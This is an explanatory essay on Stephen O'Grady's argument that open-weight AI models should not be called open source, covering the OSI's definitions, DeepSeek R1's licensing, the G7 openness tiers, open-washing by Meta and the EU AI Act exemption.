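# Stephen O'Grady on open-weight models and the meaning of open source

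## What open source promises and what a release of weights provides

Open-source software is free for anyone to run, read, change and share. Its developers publish the source code, the instructions that programmers write and edit, under a licence that grants those permissions. AI companies have borrowed the term for a different kind of release. A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training, which are needed to run it. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence. The company usually keeps the training data and much of the training code private.

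Stephen O'Grady is principal analyst at RedMonk, which calls itself "the developer-focused industry analyst firm" on its *Team* page. He says he co-founded the firm in November 2002. He argues that "open source" should describe source code and that AI models need their own term. He made the case at length in RedMonk's *The Narrows Bridge*, a post published while the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the accepted definition of open source, was still drafting a version for AI. Some of RedMonk's clients have a stake in the matter. The disclosure in RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft as customers, and Meta, DeepSeek and the OSI as non-customers.

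### The Open Source Definition and the four freedoms

The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) Open Source Definition (OSD) dates from 1998 and descends from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-run version of the Linux operating system. It has ten criteria, nearly all of which concern the wording of a licence. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives the reasoning behind each. An open-source licence has to let anyone sell the program or give it away. It has to allow modified versions and give the same rights to everyone who receives a copy, without a further agreement. It cannot exclude any person, group or field of work; the OSI's examples of fields are business and genetic research. A clause that bars certain users, purposes or scales of use is a use restriction, and a single one disqualifies the licence. In RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, O'Grady grants that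 open-source licences can be hard to explain but stresses that code either is open source or it isn't.

One criterion requires a program to come with its source code, in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying it. The OSI does not accept deliberately scrambled code or the intermediate output of a translator as source code. A compiled program, the version a machine executes, is close to useless for making changes. When the OSI took up the question of what the equivalent of source code is for a model, nobody had a clear answer, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*.

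The Open Source Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) in October 2024. It starts from four freedoms that the Free Software Foundation, the group behind the older term "free software", had formulated for programs. Participants at the Initiative's workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa reworded them for AI. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works and inspect its components, to modify it for any purpose, and to share it with or without changes. The Initiative added that people need access to the preferred form for making modifications to exercise these freedoms. The OSAID therefore lists the parts that a developer must hand over and sets conditions on the licence.

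### The parts of a model

| Part | What it is | What the OSAID requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Release under OSI-approved terms |
| Code to run the model | Software that loads the weights and turns an input into an output | Complete source code under an OSI-approved licence |
| Training code | Software that filters and prepares the data and carries out the training, with the settings used | Complete source code under an OSI-approved licence |
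| Training data | The text and other material the model learns from | Detailed information about all of it, but not all of the data itself |
| Documentation | Research papers, user guides, and model cards (short fact sheets about a model) | Nothing beyond the information about the data |

The bottom row reflects a vote by OSI volunteers on which parts people need. They rated model cards "likely not required" and research papers and user guides "maybe required", and the final text requires none of them.

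Training data gave the OSI the most trouble. Its standard is that a skilled person should be able to build a "substantially equivalent" system from what the developer discloses. That means an account of where the data came from, how the developer selected and labelled it, and what the filters removed. The OSI then sorts data into four classes, according to what the law lets a developer do with it:

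- Open data is data that anyone may copy, change and redistribute. The developer must share it.
- Public data is open to inspection for as long as it stays online. The developer must say exactly where to find it.
- Obtainable data is available from someone else, perhaps for a fee. Again the developer must say where.
- Unshareable data is data the developer cannot pass on, such as patients' records. The developer must describe it closely enough that a hospital could assemble a dataset of identical structure from its own patients.

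The OSI states the duty to share open data in its FAQ, not in the definition itself, which requires only descriptions and listings of the data. People also disagree about whether the OSI should have required all the data. Red Hat, which sells open-source software, would set the minimum lower than the OSI does, at openly licensed weights combined with open-source software.

### A release of weights, freedom by freedom

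O'Grady's posts make particular points that apply to a release of only the weights and the code to run them, but they do not go through the four freedoms in order. These points concern hardware, the number of organisations that could retrain a large model, copyright and inherited licences. The rest of the explanation in this section is general and follows from the OSI's texts and from how models work.

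A release of weights comes closest to the promise of open source on use. Anyone with the files can run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot later switch that copy off or quietly alter it. Use is still limited by the licence and the hardware. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, has 671 billion weights, and although it uses 37 billion of them for each fragment of text, the whole set has to sit in memory. The worked example in the company's paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), spreads it over 16 Nvidia H800 processors in two machines. O'Grady makes the same point about Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, which is in his view very unlikely to run locally, whereas IBM designs its Granite models, with 30 billion weights or fewer, for companies' own premises. So a licence may allow everyone to run a model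 that not everyone has the hardware to run. This is true of some ordinary software too, though seldom to this degree.

Releasing the weights only partly lets others study a model. A researcher who has them can follow an input through the network layer by layer and run any test as often as the budget allows, but cannot look up what the model learned from. Guo and colleagues state that the base model under R1 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of plain web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages held many answers written by OpenAI's models. Nobody outside DeepSeek can count those answers. Not knowing the training data also makes test scores harder to trust, since a model may have been trained on the test questions. O'Grady puts this first among his reservations about benchmarks in RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026). The Open Source Initiative adds in its explainer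 on open weights that without the training code or snapshots saved during training, an auditor has little hope of finding the point at which a bias entered.

The freedom to modify covers two activities. One is fine-tuning, further training of an existing model to change its behaviour, which requires only the weights. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, objects that users cannot customise open-weight models to "remotely the same degree" as open-source ones, and the OSI describes what outsiders can contribute as superficial fine-tuning. DeepSeek's own work is evidence against the word "superficial". The company fine-tuned published models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama) on 800,000 samples generated with R1, a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model distilled in this way solved 72.6% of the problems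 in a 2024 American mathematics competition on a single try. A Qwen model of the same size reached 47.0% when the researchers instead used large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Both methods started from Qwen's published weights and did not require the data Alibaba had used. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can also fine-tune a public model in ways that weaken its safety protections.

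The other activity is rebuilding. Someone who wants to know how the model would have turned out without a certain body of text, or who must remove that text for legal reasons, has to train again on changed data, which is impossible with the weights alone. A contributor to the OSI forum thread *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition* compared Llama with the database program PostgreSQL. If every compiled copy of PostgreSQL vanished, its developers could recompile it at once from the source, but if Llama's weights vanished, no outsider could restore them without the data and the code. The OSI replies that training is hard to repeat reliably even for a system's creators, and that practitioners do not necessarily use the original data when they modify a trained model. O'Grady thinks the loss is real in principle but small in practice, at least for the biggest models,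 because he reckons that two or three organisations at most could build their own replacement even with all the data. His argument rests on cost, so it is weaker for small models.

Whether users may share a model's weights depends on its licence. The MIT licence, a short, permissive software licence that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) approved long ago, lets anyone pass the weights on, altered or not, if they keep the copyright notice. The OSI's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* reports a survey in which about half of the models carried no licence, so users could not easily tell what they were allowed to do. Other developers write their own licences with use restrictions. Models under such licences are weights-available, and the licence alone is enough to keep them from being open source.

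Open-source licences work through copyright, and no one is sure that copyright covers weights. In *Open source is at a crossroads*, a Changelog podcast interview after the release of Llama 2, O'Grady called weights "basically a string of numbers" and wondered whether anyone could license them. Three years later, in September 2026, he still described the law as unsettled and said that if copyright does not apply to weights, licences based on it cannot be used for them. The OSI takes no position on the question. It asks for OSI-approved "licences" for code but "terms" for weights, because it does not yet know which legal instrument will work for weights.

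Finally, many models are fine-tuned versions of other models, and a developer who builds on someone else's weights cannot grant rights that the original owner withheld. A user who wants to know whether a fine-tuned model is free to share has to check the original model's licence as well.

### The case of DeepSeek R1

O'Grady examined the licensing of DeepSeek's models in *DeepSeek and the Enterprise*, which RedMonk published within a week of R1's release. He wrote that all of the models carried the MIT licence, which would in theory make them legitimate open-source software. But DeepSeek had trained certain versions on Llama, which is not open source because of the restrictions in Meta's licence, so he concluded that those versions could not be open source either. He added that the original training data was missing.

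DeepSeek's model card allows a check on the ancestry. The release had eight models in it:

| Models | Built from | Licence of the parent |
|---|---|---|
| R1 and R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek's own model licence |
| Four distilled models (1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights) | Qwen2.5 | Apache 2.0, which the OSI approves |
| Distilled model, 8 billion weights | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 licence |
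| Distilled model, 70 billion weights | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Llama 3.3 licence |

His objection therefore applies to two of the eight models, and neither is R1 itself. "Trained on Llama" here means that DeepSeek fine-tuned two Llama models on R1's output, so they inherit Meta's weights.

O'Grady's reading is that Meta's terms carry over to the distilled models built on Llama. DeepSeek's release note describes all six distilled models as "fully open-sourced" and invites readers to "distill & commercialize freely". The model card notes that the two Llama parents were "originally licensed" under the Llama licences, but doesn't specify what terms bind a user now. O'Grady's reading is safer because DeepSeek can waive its own rights but not Meta's, though it assumes that a licence on weights is enforceable.

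His statement that everything carried the MIT licence was too broad. A contributor to the OSI forum thread *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?* pointed out that DeepSeek had released only the code for its V2 and V3 models under MIT. The weights came under DeepSeek's own agreement, which expressly did not license the training data. R1 is derived from V3. This is a smaller problem than the Llama ancestry, because DeepSeek owned V3 and could release R1 on new terms. It later released a version of V3 under MIT as well.

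O'Grady was right about the data, and later disclosures have changed little. The peer-reviewed version of Guo and colleagues' paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which *Nature* published in September 2025, provides samples of the data from one training stage and the prompts for the reinforcement learning, but not the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train the base model. In June 2026, O'Grady credited DeepSeek with releasing reinforcement-learning code and distillation scripts, though not the full pipeline. But the *Nature* paper lists only the code for running R1, and the *DeepSeek R1* entry in the European Open Source AI Index, whose researchers grade models on openness, records no training code in the repository.

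R1 therefore falls short of the OSAID on both data information and training code, even though the OSI has approved its licence for software. O'Grady has changed his label for such models. In May 2026 he called any model under an OSI-approved licence "fully open" and kept "open weight" for those with restrictions. Within weeks, following a scheme from the G7 governments, he was calling the OSI-licensed models "open weights". In the forum thread on R1, a contributor from the European index called DeepSeek's models "at best 'open weights'", more open than some better-known rivals but too closed for serious auditing.

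## Should AI models be called open source?

Stephen O'Grady argued in *The Narrows Bridge*, published by RedMonk in October 2024, that AI models should not be called open source. The title refers to a suspension bridge in Washington state that collapsed in high winds in 1940, four months after it opened. He feared that the Open Source AI Definition would not survive its critics either, though he promised to help it succeed if the Open Source Initiative went ahead. Mark Collier, who took part in the drafting, had observed that the group began with the name "Open Source AI" and then set out to define it, whereas O'Grady would have dropped the name.

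O'Grady's argument has four premises. First, models are a different kind of asset from source code. Second, any definition that covers data has to compromise, and a compromise that needs explaining will fail to win support. Third, a disputed AI definition would damage trust in the Open Source Definition (OSD). Fourth, companies that ignored the OSD would ignore a new definition too.

### A different kind of asset

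O'Grady compares software to apples and AI to an apple pie. Source code is one ingredient of an AI project, and usually not the most important. The data and weights work differently from code, and the law treats them differently.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) agrees with nearly all of this. It writes that by 2022 the technical and economic differences between software and AI had convinced it that it could not simply translate the Open Source Definition. But it drew the opposite conclusion from O'Grady, arguing that people who use AI need the same freedoms as people who use software, so someone has to work out what those freedoms require. The OSI has the stronger argument, because two very different things can share a word. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *open weights open source* points out that people already apply "open source" to hardware, fonts and military intelligence,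 but concedes that use restrictions are a better reason to withhold the label. O'Grady therefore has to show that the difference between code and models causes a problem for using the term, and his best example is copyright.

### Copyright and the OpenMDW licence

Others share O'Grady's doubt that copyright covers weights. McCoy Smith, a lawyer, asked in the title of a webinar he gave whether copyright was the "wrong answer" for open-source AI. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists the webinar among its materials.

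If copyright does not cover model weights, nobody needs a copyright licence to copy them. A permissive licence such as MIT would then offer freedoms that people already had, and the developer would lose little beyond the power to make them keep the copyright notice. A developer whose licence restricts use would lose much more, because it would have to rely on contract, which generally binds only those who agreed to it. The legal doubt is therefore a bigger problem for licences like Meta's than for most open-source ones. The exceptions are open-source licences that require people to share their changes on the same terms, since that requirement also rests on copyright.

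Other rights may cover weights too. Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, lists patents and database rights, which in some countries protect the work of assembling a collection of data. Mike Dolan, a senior vice-president at the nonprofit Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, was asking the OSI to approve OpenMDW-1.1, a licence the foundation had written for models. OpenMDW-1.1 gives permission under every copyright, patent, database right and trade secret in a release, so nobody has to work out which of these rights exist. It covers weights, code, data and documentation in one text. Anyone who passes the material on must keep the licence and the notices, and the licence does not limit what people do with a model's outputs.

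Dolan submitted OpenMDW-1.1 to the Open Source Initiative on 13 August 2026, after Nvidia had adopted it for 19 models. Later that month, *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a post on the licence's own website, counted 48 groups of models from 12 groups of publishers under OpenMDW-1.1 or its predecessor. The ModelGo licences had been submitted earlier, although Dolan said he knew of no previous submission of a licence for AI models. The Initiative's board discussed them in December 2025, and its minutes describe them as the first "serious" open-source AI licence it had received.

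Much of the argument over OpenMDW-1.1 is about a clause that ends the licence of anyone who sues, claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, unless the other side sued first. Apache 2.0 has a similar clause for patents only. Extending it to copyright matters more for a model than for most software, because developers train models on other people's work. A novelist who sued over the use of her books in training could lose her right to use the model.

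Dolan replied in the review thread, *For Approval*, that some objections rested on views about what open-source licences ought to do about copyright, not on the OSD. Richard Fontana of Red Hat answered that the approved licence Dolan cited as a precedent ends only over patent suits. By September the thread had passed 90 messages, and O'Grady wrote for RedMonk that concerns about the clause and the definitions might cause the application to fail. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had encouraged the submission. In the OSI's mid-September newsletter, *Linux’s 35th Anniversary and the Open Frontier* (2026), its executive director, Duane O'Brien, still expected a "messy" process of discussion and debate.

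Approval alone would not make Nvidia's models open-source AI, because the OSAID requires more than a licence. But it would show that a licence written for models can meet the criteria written for software, which would weaken O'Grady's first premise.

### Data and the need to explain

O'Grady's second premise is that the OSI's critics have the more persuasive argument because it is simpler. They can say in one sentence that the OSD requires all the source code while the OSAID does not require all the data. The OSI's reply involves privacy law, the size of the datasets and four classes of data. O'Grady wrote both arguments as headlines to show the difference, and quoted the political adage "If you're explaining, you're losing." He added that reporters already misdescribed software licences, even though they could check one simply by looking at the OSI's list.

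The OSI defends the compromise by describing how it arrived there. The volunteers who voted on the parts of a model did so in early 2024, in four groups that each studied one system (BLOOM, OpenCV, Llama 2 or Pythia). Training data came out as "maybe required". The organisers admit that they drew the line for inclusion arbitrarily, just above that result, and then tested whether a definition without a data requirement would let in models that plainly were not open source. Volunteers set out to review 13 systems. The OSI sorted those it could judge:

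| Result | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder, T5 |
| Would pass under a different licence | BLOOM, StarCoder2, Falcon |
| Failed for lack of required parts | Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2, Mixtral |

The test gave the result the OSI had hoped for. The OSI was also worried about Pythia, a research model whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States. A rule requiring the data might have excluded Pythia, one of the most open models available.

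Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends software users' rights, objects that the OSAID requires too little, the opposite of the companies' objection. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Kühn (2024) argues that the public cannot reproduce how a system was made without its training data, which weakens the freedoms to study and modify it. He says that the OSI dropped the requirement to release this data because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet. The OSI's own history supports him on the motive, since its board insisted on real examples that passed.

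Kühn also suspects that the process gave too much weight to parties who would profit from the label. Two of the eight people in the Llama 2 group worked for Meta. But Llama 2 failed, and of the five systems that passed, only Google's T5 came from a large company, so the results do little to support this suspicion. A contributor to the OSI forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* similarly complains that Mistral, a French AI company, can put an Apache licence on its weights, keep the data and code private, and still benefit from open-washing. This is a fair complaint against judging a model by its licence alone, but not against the OSAID, which Mistral's Mixtral failed. A narrower objection still applies to the OSAID, which is that a developer can publish all the code and a full description of the data and pass without letting outsiders see the data itself.

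Kühn would have published the text as "recommendations". He notes that the OSD appeared at least twelve years after free programs were widely used, and he expects the equivalent for AI to take at least another decade. The OSI thought it did not have that long. When it proposed in 2023 to finish in 2025, its partners objected that "open source AI" would lose any clear meaning by then and that European regulators would write their own definition.

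The volunteers' reviews give some support to O'Grady's point about explanation. Most of the volunteers could not finish because they could not find the documents they needed. Anyone can look up a software licence in a minute, but applying the OSAID requires searching through papers and repositories and getting help from the developer. The OSI concluded that it should keep certifying licences and not try to certify whole systems.

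O'Grady called adoption of the OSAID "minimal" in 2026. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), from a British body that promotes open technology, likewise states that the definition "did not gain support". This poor take-up fits his prediction but does not prove his explanation for it. Companies have their own reasons to keep data and code private, and a definition short enough for a headline would not have changed those reasons. Kühn's version would have required more of them. Using other names has not solved the problem of data either. In RedMonk's *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* (2026), O'Grady found no consensus on how to license data or on who should decide.

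### Trust in the older definition

O'Grady worried most that doubts about the OSAID would spread to the OSD. Kühn's reaction, days after the release, is the clearest example. He had always been able to say that anything the OSI called open source gave users all the rights they deserved. He no longer could, and he planned to run for the OSI's board to have the OSAID repealed. There was also strain inside the OSI. LWN, a Linux news site, quoted a board member as saying that the drafting had brought in valuable people who "may not have always affiliated themselves with open source", and that this was good but also "problematic".

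This is evidence about people's confidence in the OSI. The OSD's ten criteria have not changed, so what matters for software is whether the OSI now applies them less strictly. Fontana raised that worry during the OpenMDW review. In a message quoted by Dolan, he called OpenMDW-1.1 a "plain old software license" and did not want the OSI to treat it as an AI licence and adopt a "presumably looser" standard. Smith replied that the OSI has no looser standard, and that it tests a licence for AI against the OSD, like any other, and against the OSAID as well (in Fontana, 2026, *For Approval*). Nearly two years after the OSAID, the reviewers were therefore still applying the software criteria to an AI licence.

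O'Grady reports that enthusiasm for defending the Open Source Definition has declined, and that many developers now find it quaint or pedantic. He attributes this to the success of open source, which developers have come to take for granted, rather than to the Open Source AI Definition.

### Companies that ignore definitions

The last premise starts from Meta's decision to call Llama open source although its licence plainly broke the OSD. O'Grady saw no reason to expect a company that had disregarded one definition to respect another. Kühn agrees that the OSI cannot enforce its definition, because it failed to secure a trademark on "open source" in its early days.

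But O'Grady praises Google for describing its Gemma models as open while saying explicitly that they did not meet the OSI's definition. A definition without legal force can still influence companies that care about their standing with developers, and critics can measure the others against it.

O'Grady proposed a new term instead, following the example of "Fair Source". Some software companies had wanted open-source licences to include protections for their businesses, but the open-source community refused and told them to find another name, so they adopted Fair Source. O'Grady thought a similar move for AI would suit everyone. Purists could guard the software definition and worry less about what the AI term allowed. Pragmatists could settle the data question without being bound by the four freedoms, and companies would get much of the marketing benefit with less of the criticism. He had little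 preference about the name. He wrote that "public AI" had promise and that "open weights" might work, though another participant had warned that it could cause confusion.

O'Grady's fourth premise seems to apply to a new term too, since a company that ignored the OSD can ignore a new term as easily as it can ignore the OSAID. Companies have a reason to keep using "open source" if the new term has less prestige, and a reason to stretch the new term if it has as much. Marcus already complains that "open-weight" piggybacks on the good press of open source. O'Grady also argues that a new definition would remove one excuse for Meta's behaviour, the lack of any accepted standard for AI, but an accepted OSAID would have removed it too.

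The premise does mean that a new term would not discipline companies, but O'Grady's other reason for wanting one still holds. If companies abuse "open weights", they damage that term, and "open source" keeps its meaning for code. This only works if companies switch terms. The Fair Source companies did, but they had accepted that they could not use the old one. O'Grady knew that his plan depended on agreement, and wrote that the name mattered less than consensus.

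### The G7's four tiers

Some of that agreement came in May 2026, when the digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, approved a non-binding paper titled *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language*. The paper treats openness as a spectrum. Under it, anyone who calls an AI "open" should state at least which components they have released and whether restrictions apply. Its four tiers of openness are based on five elements: use restrictions, weights, the code needed to run the model, training code and training data. In June O'Grady applied the tiers to the 68 models he was then tracking for RedMonk, 28 of which were closed.

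| G7 tier | What the developer releases | Licence | O'Grady's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, all code, all training data | Open source | 0 |
| Open Source AI | Weights, all code, and the training data unless sharing is legally or technically impossible | Open source | 0 |
| Open Weights AI | Weights and the code to run them | Open source | 20 |
| Weights Available AI | Weights and the code to run them | Restricts use | 20 |

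O'Grady says the second tier "may or may not include training data", which makes it sound looser than it is. A developer who withholds data must show that sharing it is impossible and describe it in detail instead. The G7 is stricter than the OSAID on this point.

Stephen O'Grady concluded that the G7 was in effect proposing to "deprecate" the term "open source AI" in favour of "open weights". He conceded that two of the G7 paper's tiers still use the older term, but asked whether a definition matters if no major competitive model can meet it. The paper does not propose retiring the term. The Open Source Initiative (2026), whose staff helped draft the paper over three months, says that the paper's criteria for open-source AI broadly follow the OSI's Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). By that account, the G7 adopted the OSI's term and made its definition stricter.

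So his reading rests on the count, especially the two zeros, which depend on which models he included. OLMo and Pythia provide data, code and weights, but he left them out because he considered them not competitive enough. The zeros therefore mean that no leading model qualifies, which is still striking. The even split between the lower tiers also reflects a sample of prominent models, but another count of popular models agrees with it. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) found OSI-approved licences on half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla report. In the much broader sample of *open source ai discovery*, a study presented in October 2025, only 28% of models had an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, largely because so many had no known licence.

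Everyday usage has not followed the G7 either. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, titled its 2026 survey "State of Open Source AI" and uses "open source" and "open models" interchangeably. OpenUK reports that the language has shifted from "open source" to "open weight", but titles its next passage "China now leads open source AI" and discusses DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi there. The Open Source Initiative has not given up the term, and in November 2026 it announced its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), a series of meetings on shaping the OSAID. O'Grady is right that the strict sense of "open source" describes hardly any of the models that companies compete with, but the loose sense he set out to stop is still common.

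By 2026, O'Grady no longer minded if a strict definition went unused. He wrote that pragmatists used to warn that this would happen, and that the mistake may have been to assume "that that was a bad thing". His view is close to that of Kühn, who had criticised the OSI for refusing to publish a standard that nothing could meet.

His support for the tiers is harder to reconcile with his second premise. In 2024 he saw "essentially no chance" that people would correctly interpret licences that depend on levels and shifting definitions, and told the OSI that the market cannot appreciate nuance. The G7 scheme has four levels. He acknowledged in June that the industry might not adapt to a sliding scale, but said it had no choice, because two years with the OSAID had brought no consensus. The two positions are partly compatible, because the G7 scheme needs only five elements, while the Linux Foundation's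 Model Openness Framework grades 17, and a buyer choosing among leading models mostly needs to know whether the licence restricts use. But the names of the two lower tiers then have to be clear, and O'Grady's own posts show how easily they get confused.

| O'Grady's post | Weights under an OSI-approved licence | Weights under a restrictive licence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | "Fully open" | "Open weight" |
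| June 2026 | "Open weights" | "Weights available" |
| September 2026 | "Open weight" | "Open weight" for Llama, "source available" for the largest Qwen 3.8-Max |

In May RedMonk presented the first of these schemes as an emerging industry consensus. In September Stephen O'Grady called Moonshot's Kimi K2 "open weights" but warned that it was not open source, despite its MIT branding. Under the G7's tiers, a model whose licence is not open source counts as Weights Available AI.

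## Why companies claim the open-source label

Open-washing means presenting a product as more open than its licence or released parts make it. OpenUK traces the term to software, where critics applied it to companies that called code open source despite restrictive licences. In AI, it covers both calling a model open source when its weights have a restrictive licence, as Meta did with Llama, and releasing weights under an open-source licence while keeping the training data and code secret, as DeepSeek did with R1.

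O'Grady mainly attacks the restrictive licences. In 2024 he wrote of "willful misuse" of the term open source, but his main essays on the subject do not use the word "open-washing". The journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols used a similar phrase in *Meta can call Llama 2 open source as much as it likes* (2023), accusing Meta of "open source washing" a proprietary model.

### The 2023 argument

O'Grady explained the incentive to claim the label in RedMonk's *Why Open Source Matters* (2023), just over two weeks after Meta released Llama 2. Developers trust open source because they never have to check how many users they have or how much they earn before using it. A company that applies the name to restricted code wants "the marketing bump from open source with the exclusivity of a proprietary software model". Accurate names such as "source available" don't have the same appeal. O'Grady doesn't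 object to restrictive or closed licences, only to calling them open source.

O'Grady concedes that a single mislabelled project does little harm, but asks what would happen if every project did the same. He takes this test from Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. If every project restricted its users, developers would face many conflicting terms, and some could not use certain projects. He asks readers to imagine that Facebook could use Linux but Amazon, Google and Microsoft could not. In July he had made much the same point to Vaughan-Nichols with the roles reversed, and Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source* reproduces the line: "Imagine if Linux was open source unless you worked at Facebook." He also expected restrictions to grow, because companies had already shown they would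 change their licences without asking anyone.

The argument works better against false labels than against restrictive licences. Programmers build software from hundreds of components, so clashing licences can stop a project. They seldom combine models in this way, and restrictions mostly pass down from a model to its fine-tuned versions. A false label is closer to Kant's example of the false promise, which works only as long as most people keep their promises. If every company called restricted models open source, people could no longer tell from the name what they were allowed to do, and it would lose the value that made companies want it. But this gives Meta little reason to stop, since one company can profit from the name while others protect it.

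O'Grady was replying to Matt Asay, a columnist who had worked at Amazon's cloud business. In *The open source licensing war is over* (2023), Asay agreed that Llama 2 was not open source but called the objection pedantic. He wrote that the purpose of open source had always been easy access to good software, and that developers had long settled for "open enough". He thought Llama 2 was open enough for 99.999% of them. O'Grady answered that developers can ignore licences only because the definition of open source protects them.

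Asay's column mistakenly describes a ban on commercial use as Llama 2's only restriction. The licence allowed commercial use by all but the largest companies. The mistake supports O'Grady's argument, because with a standard open-source licence, nobody has to read the terms to know whether a business may use the product. Asay is right, though, that the clause about the largest companies directly affects very few developers.

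### The Llama and Gemma licences

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced Llama 2 with the words "Open source drives innovation", but what Fortune (2023) called a "little-noticed clause" excluded Meta's biggest rivals. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) still has the clause. Any company whose products had "greater than 700 million monthly active users" in the month before the model's release must request a licence, "which Meta may grant to you in its sole discretion".

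Stefano Maffulli, who then led the Open Source Initiative (OSI), described the clause as also excluding a start-up that "grows as big". The clause is narrower than that, because it counts users only at the time of release. A start-up that passed 700 million users later would keep its rights to that version and need a separate licence only for the next one. O'Grady's Linux comparison is also a little too strong, because Meta could still grant Google or Microsoft a licence.

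The licence also requires anyone who distributes Llama 4, or a product containing it, to display "Built with Llama". Anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property loses the licence. This clause is a broader version of the one that has held up OpenMDW-1.1. Users must also follow Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which bars military uses and lists critical infrastructure and heavy machinery among dangerous fields. The policy does not give people living in the European Union, or companies based there, the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, but they may use products that other companies build with those models.

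The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* identifies two terms that break the Open Source Definition, the limit on large companies and the acceptable use policy, either of which would be enough to disqualify the license.

OpenUK, Meta's launch partner, had agreed to support Llama 2 under the accurate name "open innovation" and says that nobody could legitimately call it open source. Zuckerberg still chose "open source", the better-known term. This fits O'Grady's account of the incentive well, but it doesn't show how much the label contributed to Llama's popularity, which OpenUK also attributes to heavy spending on marketing and policy work.

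Google's Gemma, which RedMonk contrasted with Llama in 2024, shows that a company could release weights under a restrictive licence without calling them open source. Google later dropped the restrictions and released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in April 2026.

O'Grady disclosed at the end of the essay that Google, Amazon and Microsoft, the companies shut out in his Linux example, were RedMonk customers at the time and that Meta was not. The essay also criticised Red Hat, another customer, for "flirting with the limits of license compliance". Readers can easily check his claims about Llama and Gemma against the licences, so those claims do not depend on his neutrality.

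### The European exemption

Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, researchers at Radboud University, stress a legal incentive that O'Grady's essays leave out. The European Union's AI Act places lighter duties on companies that provide open-source models, so a company may save work if its model qualifies. Their 2024 survey of more than 45 models found that most of those described as open were open-weight at best, according to OpenUK.

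The Act normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation for regulators and to supply information to companies that build on the model. Article 53 removes both duties if the model meets two conditions:

- Its licence is free and open-source, and lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model.
- The developer publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use.

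The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence allows only non-commercial use or restricts companies with more than a certain number of users.

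Under this test, calling Llama open source gains Meta nothing, because the 700-million-user clause disqualifies the licence. Companies can benefit from the other kind of open-washing, since a model released under Apache 2.0 can qualify even if the training data itself is kept secret, provided that the model is below the systemic-risk level. Marketing explains Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source better than the exemption does, because Meta used the label a year before the Act became law, though European lawmakers were already debating it.

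### A tactic, not a business model

The label costs nothing, but training a model can cost billions. In September 2026 RedMonk quoted Matt Garman, head of Amazon's cloud business: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." O'Grady's answer was that open weights, like open source before them, are "a tactic, not a business model". The money has to come from somewhere else, and he describes four sources:

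- **Sales of something else.** Nvidia sells the processors that models run on, and IBM sells software and consulting. Alibaba and Google want customers for their clouds.
- **Subsidy from another business.** Google and Meta can pay for models out of their advertising profits.
- **Venture money.** Investors bet on the future value of start-ups such as Moonshot and DeepSeek.
- **State support.** China has an $8 billion national fund for AI and sees open weights as a way to lead the field by 2030.

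Some companies have more than one of these reasons. O'Grady rejects the charge that China's support amounts to price dumping, arguing that the same charge would apply to open source in general.

A company that releases open models as a tactic will stop when the releases no longer help the business that funds them. O'Grady suggests that uncertain economics "may account for some regressions" from open to closed. By then he was tracking 96 models, 51% of them open in some fashion, down from 59% (40 of 68) in June. He had added 28 models since June, so the lower share does not show that companies were moving from open to closed.

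### Reversals and delays

Meta has changed course most often. It released Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model. By O'Grady's count, it took 96 days to do the same for Llama 3.1, and it never released the weights of Behemoth, a later model. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which Quartz (2026) called a departure from the Llama releases. Four months later Meta promised to return to open weights. On 10 August Hugging Face (2026), the main website for sharing models, announced the release of Muse Glimmer, a small model distilled from Muse.

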